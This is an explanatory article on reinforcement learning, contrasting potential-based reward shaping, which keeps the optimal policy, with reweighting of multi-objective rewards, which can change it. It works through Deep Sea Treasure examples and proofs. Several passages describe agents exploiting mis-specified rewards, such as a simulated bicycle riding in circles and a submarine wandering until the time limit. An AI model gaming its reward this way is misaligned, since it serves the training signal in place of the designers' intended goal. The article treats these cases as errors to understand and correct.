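# Reward weights and potential-based reward shaping: which changes to a reward change the optimal policy

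## What do reward shaping and reward weights each do?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers choose the reward, and they often have to change their first attempt because the agent learns too slowly or learns something nobody wanted. Reward shaping adds extra reward along the way to make the task easier to learn. Reweighting applies when the reward is a sum of several parts, such as speed and safety, and changes how much each part counts. The two can look almost the same in code, since both change the number the agent receives, but one well-known form of shaping never changes which behaviour is best, whereas reweighting may.

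### States, policies and value

A state describes the agent's situation, such as its position on a map, and an action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each available action a probability. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

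The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. A reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return at γ = 0.9 and the full 10 at γ = 1.

Two runs of the same policy can produce different returns because the environment or the policy itself may be random, so policies are compared by their average return. The policy value J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start state. Optimality is always relative to a particular reward: a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value under that reward, and two policies can tie. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

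### What shaping is for

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. A robot arm may receive nothing until it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, and an agent that starts by moving at random will rarely get that far. The designer often knows something useful, for example that a hand near the object is better placed than one far away. Shaping turns that knowledge into a supplementary reward F, so that the agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward. The purpose of the task does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on the sum while its performance is still measured by R alone.

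A carelessly chosen F can defeat that purpose. In the standard example, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it shaping rewards along the way. The agent learned to ride in circles because that earned more reward than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, typically a higher number for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then

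F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential. A step towards the goal earns a bonus and a step back loses it, so a path that returns to its starting state earns no net shaping reward. Ng and his co-authors proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it also preserves the ordering of all policies by their returns.

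### What weights are for

Unlike shaping, reward weights set the trade-off between objectives. The operator of a hydroelectric reservoir, for example, wants to produce power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods, and these aims conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce the vector reward, which has one component for each objective. The policy value J(π) is then also a vector, with separate expected returns for power, irrigation and flood risk.

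Value vectors cannot always be ranked. If one policy produces more power and another causes less flooding, neither is better until somebody decides how to trade power against flooding. No such decision is needed when one policy does at least as well as another on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The first policy then dominates the second, which can be discarded. The value vectors of the undominated policies form the Pareto front, where a policy can do better on one objective only by doing worse on another.

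The simplest way to choose among policies is weighted-sum scalarisation. The designer fixes a list of weights w, multiplies each component of the reward vector r by its weight, and adds the results to get a single number, w·r. As *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the agent then faces an ordinary problem with one reward. Because returns and expectations are sums, a policy with value vector J(π) has value w·J(π) under the weighted reward. Anyone who knows the value vectors can therefore score every policy under any weights without training anything. Other ways of combining objectives lack this convenience. If the designer's satisfaction is a nonlinear function of the outcomes, the function has to be applied to the accumulated reward vector, because applying it to each step's reward and adding the results gives the wrong answer.

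A weight sets how much one unit of an objective adds to the total. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice of policy, since doubling every weight doubles every score. By convention, the weights are positive and add up to 1. An objective's influence also depends on its units, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 do not make the first objective nine times as influential if the second is measured in much larger numbers. Outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights either. Hayes and colleagues warn that a designer cannot expect to double average power output by doubling the reward for power.

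### A submarine with two objectives

Deep Sea Treasure is small enough to check all of this by hand. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for learning with several objectives. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A move off the grid leaves it where it is. Ten cells hold treasure, and the more valuable treasures are further away. The reward has a time component, which is −1 on every step, and a treasure component, which is the treasure's value on the step that reaches it and zero on all other steps. A run ends at the first treasure or after 1,000 actions.

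The relevant version here is the Convex Deep Sea Treasure from *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017). It changes the treasure values so that a weighted sum can select each of the ten best routes, given suitable weights. In the original grid, two policies cover every choice of weights, according to *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The name "convex" does not reliably identify the 2017 version. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a "convex version" with treasures worth from 0.7 to 23.7, and the default map in the software library documented on the Farama Foundation's *Deep Sea Treasure* page comes from yet another paper.

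Mannion and colleagues set γ = 1, so a route's value vector is just minus its number of steps, followed by its treasure. The seven-step route to the treasure worth 78 has the value (−7, 78). With a weight of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on treasure, its score is

0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × 78 = −6.3 + 7.8 = 1.5.

The table gives the ten routes and their scores under three pairs of weights, with the time weight first.

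| Steps | Treasure | Score at (0.9, 0.1) | Score at (0.75, 0.25) | Score at (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.7 | 6.25 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.3 | 10.75 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 78 | **1.5** | 14.25 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 86 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| 9 | 92 | 1.1 | 16.25 | 21.3 |
| 13 | 112 | −0.5 | 18.25 | 24.5 |
| 14 | 116 | −1.0 | **18.5** | **25.0** |
| 17 | 122 | −3.1 | 17.75 | 24.7 |
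| 19 | 124 | −4.7 | 16.75 | 23.9 |

None of the ten routes dominates another, because each longer route reaches a more valuable treasure. The direct route to the treasure worth 78 dominates a detour that reaches it in nine steps, so the detour can be excluded. An agent could also toss a coin to choose between two routes, and its expected value would then be halfway between theirs. Under fixed weights, such a mixture never scores higher than the better of the two routes, so the ten routes are enough to find an optimum.

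Now suppose the designer keeps the weights at (0.9, 0.1) and adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 10 at the start and 0 at every treasure. The potentials of the cells in between cancel, whatever their values, so each route loses exactly 10. The seven-step route falls from 1.5 to −8.5 and the eight-step route from 1.4 to −8.6, so the seven-step route is still ahead by 0.1. In general, if the potential is zero wherever a run ends, shaping changes the value of every policy from J(π) to J(π) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so shaping does not change how the policies rank.

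Changing the weights from w to w′ instead adds (w′ − w)·J(π), which depends on π. Moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) raises the score of the seven-step route by 17 points and that of the fourteen-step route by 26, enough to move the longer route from eighth place to first. The treasure collected does not rise in proportion to its weight. The weight triples, but the treasure that the optimal policy collects rises by only about half, from 78 to 116.

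Changing the weights does not always change the optimal policy. Moving from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.7, 0.3) changes every score in the table, and the seventeen-step route replaces the thirteen-step route in second place, which drops to third. The new objective therefore ranks some pairs of policies differently, but the fourteen-step route is optimal under both. With ten routes and a continuous range of weights, many changes in the weights are bound to leave the optimal policy the same, because the winner can change only at particular breakpoints. Other changes to a reward can also preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that do so, and potential-based shaping is only one kind among them.

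### Training reward, optimal policy, learned policy

So far, "the best policy" has meant the policy that is best in theory. Real agents have to find that policy, and discussions of reward changes often conflate three things that can differ.

The training reward is the single number, after any weighting and shaping, that the learner is trained to maximise. Designers control it directly. That reward and the environment together determine the optimal policy, which exists whether or not any agent finds it. The learned policy is what the agent does at the end of training. The learning gap is the difference in value between the optimal policy and the learned one, both measured by the training reward.

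For some algorithms the gap closes in theory. Q-learning, the method Mannion and colleagues used, estimates the return from taking each action in each state (a Q-value) and updates the estimate after every step. These estimates converge to the right values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and a table stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair. No real training run can try every action infinitely often, and neural networks don't store a separate estimate for each pair. A finite run can still be good enough on a small grid. Mannion and colleagues trained agents under 100 different pairs of weights on the convex map, and together the agents learned all ten routes.

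Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, but it can change how soon the agent finds it, and so which policy the agent has learned when the training budget runs out. Müller and Kudenko stress that any speedup depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the size of the original rewards, which together determine whether the agent can use the shaping reward to guide its exploration.

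Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a fixed evaluation criterion. Their training scores are not comparable, because the same route can score 25.0 under one pair of weights and 18.5 under another. Suppose the criterion is the weighted sum at (0.7, 0.3) and there are three agents. The first trains at (0.9, 0.1), learns perfectly and takes the seven-step route. Its learning gap is zero, but it scores 18.5 on the criterion. The second trains on the criterion itself but stops improving too early and settles for the thirteen-step route. Its learning gap is 0.5, but it scores 24.5, which is 6 points more than the first agent. The third trains at (0.75, 0.25), learns perfectly and takes the fourteen-step route. It scores 25.0, the highest possible score on the criterion, although it trained with different weights.

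## Why does potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

In the submarine example, shaping took exactly 10 points off every route because the potentials of the cells in between cancelled. The same cancellation happens in any Markov decision process, even with random transitions and discounting, and it is enough to prove the result of Ng and colleagues. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace that result back to work by Porteus in 1975 and credit Ng and his co-authors with adding a partial converse.

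### The potentials cancel

Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the shaping reward F written out for each step and discounted, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Here γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over a run of n steps, shaping adds

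γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term depends on where the run ends, so it has to vanish. In a run that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs*. In a run that ends, it is zero if the designer has set the potential to zero wherever a run can stop. In both cases, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return.

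For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 8 and 0, the shaping rewards are 2.5, 2.2 and −8, and their discounted sum is 2.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = −2. If the agent goes back and forth on the way, so that the potentials are 2, 5, 2, 5, 8 and 0, the shaping rewards are 2.5, −3.2, 2.5, 2.2 and −8, and their discounted sum is still −2.

Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every run that starts in s₀, so it changes the expected return of every policy from J(π) to J(π) − Φ(s₀). If the start state is random, the constant subtracted is the average potential over the possible start states, which doesn't depend on the policy. Shaping therefore preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their expected returns, so a policy within 0.1 of the best stays within 0.1 of the best.

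A plain progress bonus, like the one that sent the bicycle in circles, lacks this property. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, there is no discounting, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1 in total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping also subtracts 3 for the step back, so the two steps total −2, as in the original task.

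Bahrpeyma notes that individual moves around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards. Standing still can earn them too. Suppose the potential is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent that stands still away from the goal gets a shaping reward of −9 + 10 = 1 on every step. Over an endless run, these rewards have a discounted sum of 10. An agent that walks to the goal also collects exactly 10 in discounted shaping reward, so standing still gives it no advantage.

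### The same shift in every state

Many learning algorithms compare actions within a state rather than whole policies, so it helps to have the result in that form too. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

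where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Ng and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides. They then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it off again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The last Φ(s′) can sit inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. With Q̂(s, a) as shorthand for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

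Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ is the optimal action-value function of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The values of any fixed policy shift in the same way.

For γ = 1, Ng and colleagues also need to assume that the environment has an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward, and that every policy reaches this state with probability 1. For values to shift by exactly −Φ(s), the potential must also be zero in that state.

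### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also argued the converse. According to their abstract, any transformation outside the family of potential-based shaping and multiplication of all rewards by a positive number "may yield suboptimal policies" unless one assumes more about the environment. This means that for every added term of another form, there is some environment and some task reward for which the term changes the optimal policies, not that every such term does damage in every case.

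Suppose the submarine receives a bonus of 0.2 for reaching the treasure worth 86, and no bonus anywhere else. No potential that is zero at every treasure can produce this bonus, because shaping with such a potential adds the same total to all ten routes. With weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on treasure, the bonus raises the eight-step route to that treasure from 1.4 to 1.6, so it replaces the seven-step route, at 1.5, as the optimum. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the bonus raises the eight-step route from 15.5 to 15.7, and the optimum is still the route that scores 18.5.

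Conversely, a shaping term F that preserves the optimal policy in every environment must be potential-based. Suppose two endless paths from the same state collect different discounted totals of F. Then one can construct an environment where the agent chooses between these paths and the task reward slightly favours the one with less F, so adding F reverses the choice. F must therefore have the same total along all paths from a given state. Call that total c(s). Taking one step to s′ and continuing from there gives c(s) = F + γc(s′), so F = c(s) − γc(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c.

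How far the converse reaches depends on which environments its proof is allowed to construct. Ng and colleagues' version allows any action to lead from any state to any other, as if the designer knew nothing about how the world works. In practice a designer usually knows something, for instance that a robot on a grid cannot jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds with such partial knowledge, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them. So even if a designer is unsure only about the positions of the walls, potential-based shaping is still the only kind guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged for every possible layout and every task reward.

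With more knowledge or extra conditions on the bonus, a reward change can preserve the optimal policy without being potential-based. Bahrpeyma reviews several corrections that do this, developed mainly for novelty bonuses, but each relies on assumptions that the original theorem doesn't need.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If the best policy stays the same, it is fair to ask what shaping does at all. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, gives an exact answer for Q-learning with a table. After each step the algorithm moves one table entry a fraction of the way towards a new estimate. The size of the move depends on the error,

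reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀. The second receives only the task reward r, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Give both the same experience. While the second table still exceeds the first by Φ(s), the errors are

first learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

second learner: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

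Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum turns the second line into the first. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

Equal updates lead to equal behaviour if the learner chooses actions based only on the differences between Q-values in a state. The common selection rules all do this. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest value, an ε-greedy learner does the same except for an occasional random move, and the soft-max rule gives an action a higher probability the more its value exceeds the others. For these learners, shaping amounts to supplying initial guesses about how good each state is. These guesses influence what the agent tries early on, and experience gradually overwrites them.

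Starting values can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora reports that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values keep it polynomial, at least when the environment is deterministic. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning, even though the invariance theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

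Wiewiora concludes that anyone using a table of values should initialise it with the potential instead of using shaping rewards. He extends the result to similar methods, including Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to initialise. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the two approaches are equivalent for neural networks, or for learners whose choices depend on the absolute level of the values.

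### Zero potential at the end of a run

The proof dropped the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) by assuming that the potential is zero where a run ends. This assumption is easy to violate, because the natural way to build a potential is to make it rise towards the goal, which gives the goal the highest potential.

In the submarine example with γ = 1 and weights of 0.75 on time and 0.25 on treasure, the best route takes fourteen steps to the treasure worth 116 and scores 18.5. The nineteen-step route to the treasure worth 124 scores 16.75. Suppose the potential is 3 at the treasure worth 124 and zero at the start and the other nine treasures. Shaping then adds 3 points to the nineteen-step route, raising its score to 19.75, and adds nothing to the fourteen-step route. The agent's best plan is now the nineteen-step route, even though it scores lower under the original reward.

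Müller and Kudenko explain that shaping adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on the next move, but a run that has ended has no next move. Setting the final potential to zero leaves nothing to subtract. They and Bahrpeyma credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ, although Ng and colleagues had already used it for the absorbing state of undiscounted tasks.

Giving all ten treasures a potential of 3 would leave the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 1, since every route to a treasure would gain the same 3 points. With discounting, even equal potentials could change the optimal policy, because the 3 points would be discounted less on a short route than on a long one.

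Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero in the state where training cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, a submarine with a limit of 1,000 actions could stay in a cell with a high potential until the limit and keep the bonus. This requirement applies when the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending, with no further reward to expect.

Adding a constant to every reward can introduce the same mistake, even if the designer never defines a potential. The constant is harmless in a discounted task that never ends, because all policies gain equally. Müller and Kudenko show that adding it is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, and can therefore change the optimal policy when runs end, because the potential is not zero there. In the submarine task, longer runs collect the constant more often. Adding 1 to each step's weighted reward turns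 the step penalty of 0.75 into a gain of 0.25. The best plan is then to wander until the thousandth action and pick up the treasure worth 124 on that move, for a score of 250 + 31 = 281.

### The discount factor inside F

A programmer may write the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain change in potential, and train with γ = 0.99. That looks like a negligible slip. To see what it does, split the term:

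Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is correct shaping and adds −Φ(s₀) in total, as before. The remainder pays the agent (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for every state it enters. Over a whole run it adds

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

This sum depends on where the agent goes and how long it stays there. If the potentials are positive, it rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states.

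Suppose the agent is next to the goal, in a state with potential 10. Entering the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, the goal has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. With the incorrect term, entering the goal gives 5 − 10 = −5. Staying put forever gives 0, because the potential never changes, so waiting outside the goal is better than entering it. With the correct term, each step of waiting gives 9 − 10 = −1, for a discounted sum of −10, while entering the goal still gives −5. Entering is now better by 5, which is the reward for entering the goal in the original task.

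In this example, the agent would still choose to wait if the discount factor were closer to 1, such as γ = 0.99. The leftover term would add less reward per step, but later rewards would count for more. An agent that stays forever in a state with potential Φ collects a discounted total of (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ from the leftover term, whatever γ is.

Negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, reverse the effect. The leftover term then penalizes the agent for time spent far from the goal, in addition to any penalty in the task itself. This may go unnoticed when the quickest route is already the best, but it can make the agent reject a slower, safer route that would otherwise be optimal. If F instead contains a discount that the task lacks, the leftover term has the opposite sign, so it pushes the agent away from states with high positive potentials.

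### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise the potential as they or the agent learn more. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is allowed if the shaping reward uses the potentials in the right order:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Here Φₜ is the potential in use when the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrived in s′. The agent therefore loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on arriving, even if the state's potential has changed in between. The sum telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) if the potentials are bounded and are zero at the end of each run.

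Looking up the newest potential for both states on every step breaks the cancellation. With γ = 1, suppose the agent enters a state when the state's potential is 2 and gains 2. The designer then raises the potential to 6. The agent loses 6 when it leaves, so it loses 4 points overall for reasons unrelated to the task. Over a run, the agent loses reward whenever the potential of its current state rises and gains reward whenever it falls.

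Many modern learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, which makes the order harder to keep. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling old steps. If the software updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both with the current potential, each version of the reward is valid shaping, but the shaped task changes whenever the potential does. These tasks all share an optimal policy, though nobody has shown in general how well a neural network learns while the reward keeps changing.

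Bahrpeyma argues that when the potential depends on the learner's estimates, the guarantee covers an enlarged decision problem whose states include those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original task. Müller and Kudenko note that a potential that changes over time still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that, unlike with a fixed potential, no single change to the initial Q-values reproduces the course of learning.

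### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions: turn left here, brake there. It is tempting to let the potential depend on the action and use F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but now to −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent does choose its first action. The same is true in every later state, where the optimal value of each action shifts by its own amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

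Suppose that going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 4, and the designer recommends left by giving it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts the potential from each value, leaving 2 for left and 4 for right, so a greedy agent goes right, against the recommendation. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action. The agent then compares Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which is 5 for left and 4 for right, and goes left.

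In 2015 Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a method that seemed to need no such correction. They wanted to accept any advice in the form of a reward for particular actions in particular states, without asking the adviser for a potential. Their learner builds the potential itself, by learning a second set of action values whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. When this second table has settled,

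Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), on average,

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward turns into the advice that the designer wanted to pay. Harutyunyan and co-authors argued that the necessary correction was the initial potential Φ₀. Starting the table at zero would make the correction zero as well, and the agent could choose greedily from its shaped values.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. The correction at time t is the current potential Φₜ, and Φ₀ is right only for the first state and action. Once the table has settled, its entries are far from zero, so a learner that ignores them maximises task reward plus advice. The converse theorem gives reason to be wary of such a result, because a method that adds any advice to the reward unchanged, with no correction elsewhere, cannot preserve the optimum in every environment.

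One test used a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.3, and a bad adviser gives 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it for a return of 1. If the advice counts as ordinary reward, the agent can get more by stepping away, coming back and then entering the goal, for a return of 1 + 0 + 0.09 = 1.09. The agent trained with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. When the correct potential was added back at action selection, the agent found the optimal policy. The 2015 experiments did not reveal this problem because they used only good advice.

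Even with the corrected method, the agent learned more slowly than one without advice when the adviser was good and rewarded moves towards the goal. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the way the learned potentials change over time. Positive advice keeps lowering them, so the latest potential, which the agent adds back, is lower than the ones that shaped its values earlier. The correction therefore penalizes the recommended actions.

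Their own proposal does not change the reward. The agent learns ordinary task values and biases its choice of action towards the advice, with a weight that falls to zero during training. This agent found the optimum despite the bad adviser. With a good adviser, it learned faster than the unadvised agent on the small grid, on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers chose how fast the advice fades separately for each adviser, which a designer cannot do without knowing whether the advice is good. On the small grid, they used a setting of 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, with larger numbers meaning a slower fade.

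### Same optimum, different learned policy

The theorem is about the optimal policy, and a finite training run may stop well short of that policy even when a designer meets every condition. Ng and colleagues suggested a potential close to the optimal value of each state, which is the highest expected return from that state. If the two are equal, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every inferior action has a negative one, which should make learning easy. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent improved quickly but took many more steps to converge. With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

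The reason lies in the first few updates. At the start every entry in the table equals the same number, Q₀. The first update of an entry moves it towards R + F + γQ₀, so the entry rises only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. The best action earns a shaped reward of 0, which is below the threshold, so its value falls and the agent tries a worse action. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. A mildly bad action with a shaped reward of −0.02 is above that threshold, so its value rises and the agent tends to repeat it. Many more updates would correct both errors, but training may end before then.

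Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In theory this does not affect which policy is optimal, since it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In a second grid experiment they used a potential based on the exact distance to the goal and tried initial values of −1, 0 and 1, each with several constants. When the task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial value. Wiewiora's equivalence explains this, because an initial value of 1 with the potential lowered by 1 is the same as an initial value of 0 with the original potential.

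The remedy was less reliable when each step carried a penalty of 1. Offsetting that penalty requires large negative potentials, which produce a large reward whenever an episode ends, even if it ends because time is up. Some of the five training runs converged quickly, but others got stuck going back and forth around a cell where an earlier episode had hit the time limit. Unlimited random exploration would eventually have led them to the goal.

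The constant mattered with neural networks too. Müller and Kudenko trained deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, on two standard control problems. All settings of the constant share the same optimal policy, so any difference in the results comes from a difference in the learning gap. In Cart Pole, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, constants that left the per-step reward unchanged or lowered it gave faster and better learning than no shaping. With constants that raised the per-step reward, the agent dropped the pole almost at once. At γ = 0.99, raising that reward by 1 means lowering the potentials by 100, so the step on which the pole falls gives about 100 in shaping reward, and an inexperienced learner may well treat that as success. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and every step gives a reward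 of −1, only two of the constants they tried produced agents that solved the task reliably. The better of the two raised the per-step reward by 1, which cancels the −1.

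## When does changing the weights change the optimal policy?

Müller and Kudenko could add any constant to their potentials without changing the optimal policy. Changing the reward weights can change it, because new weights shift the values of different policies by different amounts. A policy that was slightly better than another may become worse.

Under weights w, a policy's value is w·J(π), because the weights factor out of the return of every run:

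w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + … = w·(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

Moving to w′ therefore adds (w′ − w)·J(π), whereas shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy. The choice between two policies depends on the gap between their values, and changing the weights changes the gap between π and π′ by

(w′ − w)·(J(π) − J(π′)).

For example, with weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on treasure, the submarine's seven-step route scores 0.1 more than the eight-step route, which takes one more step and collects 8 more treasure. Moving an amount d of weight from time to treasure reduces this lead by d + 8d = 9d. The routes tie when d = 0.1/9, or about 0.011, so the eight-step route scores higher once the treasure weight exceeds about 0.111.

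### Why the optimum sits at a corner

With two objectives, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its values on the two objectives. Choosing between two policies at random gives expected values on the line segment between their points, so the region of achievable points is convex, meaning it has no dents.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) proved in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the region has flat sides and that each of its corners belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The result holds for tasks with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a nonzero chance of starting in each state.

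For given weights, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and higher scores lie on parallel lines further out. The optimum is the last point the line touches as it slides outwards across the region, which is normally a corner. Changing the weights tilts the line. After a small tilt, the optimum is usually still the same corner. At some angle, called a breakpoint, the line lies flat against an edge, and the policies at both ends of the edge tie, along with every mixture of the two. If the line tilts further, the optimum moves to the corner at the other end.

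Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring corners on the Pareto front almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. The submarine's task falls outside their theorem because it has a fixed start and no discounting, but it shows the same pattern. Each column of the grid holds one treasure, which the submarine can reach by a shortest route that goes right along the top row and then straight down. It switches from one route to the next by going right instead of down in one cell. On the convex map, making this change in the start cell raises the treasure from 1 to 34.

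### The nine breakpoints of the convex map

From here on, w is the weight on treasure and 1 − w the weight on time. A route with n steps and treasure T scores wT − (1 − w)n. A longer route overtakes a shorter one when the extra treasure, times w, is worth more than the extra steps, times 1 − w. The two routes tie at

w = extra steps / (extra steps + extra treasure).

The second route takes 2 more steps than the first and collects 33 more treasure, so the breakpoint between them is 2/35, or 0.057. The other breakpoints come from the same calculation for each pair of neighbouring routes that Mannion and colleagues list for their convex map.

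| Steps | Treasure | Extra treasure per extra step | Optimal for w between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 and 0.057 |
| 3 | 34 | 16.5 | 0.057 and 0.077 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 0.077 and 0.091 |
| 7 | 78 | 10 | 0.091 and 0.111 |
| 8 | 86 | 8 | 0.111 and 0.143 |
| 9 | 92 | 6 | 0.143 and 0.167 |
| 13 | 112 | 5 | 0.167 and 0.2 |
| 14 | 116 | 4 | 0.2 and 0.333 |
| 17 | 122 | 2 | 0.333 and 0.5 |
| 19 | 124 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

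The fourth column follows from the third. A weight w sets a penalty of (1 − w)/w treasure points per step, and the next route is better as long as its extra treasure per extra step exceeds that penalty. At w = 0.1 the penalty is 9, so the seven-step route, which adds 10 points per extra step, is better than the route before it, but the eight-step route adds only 8 and is worse than the seven-step one. Because the numbers in the third column fall from row to row, each route is optimal for some range of penalties.

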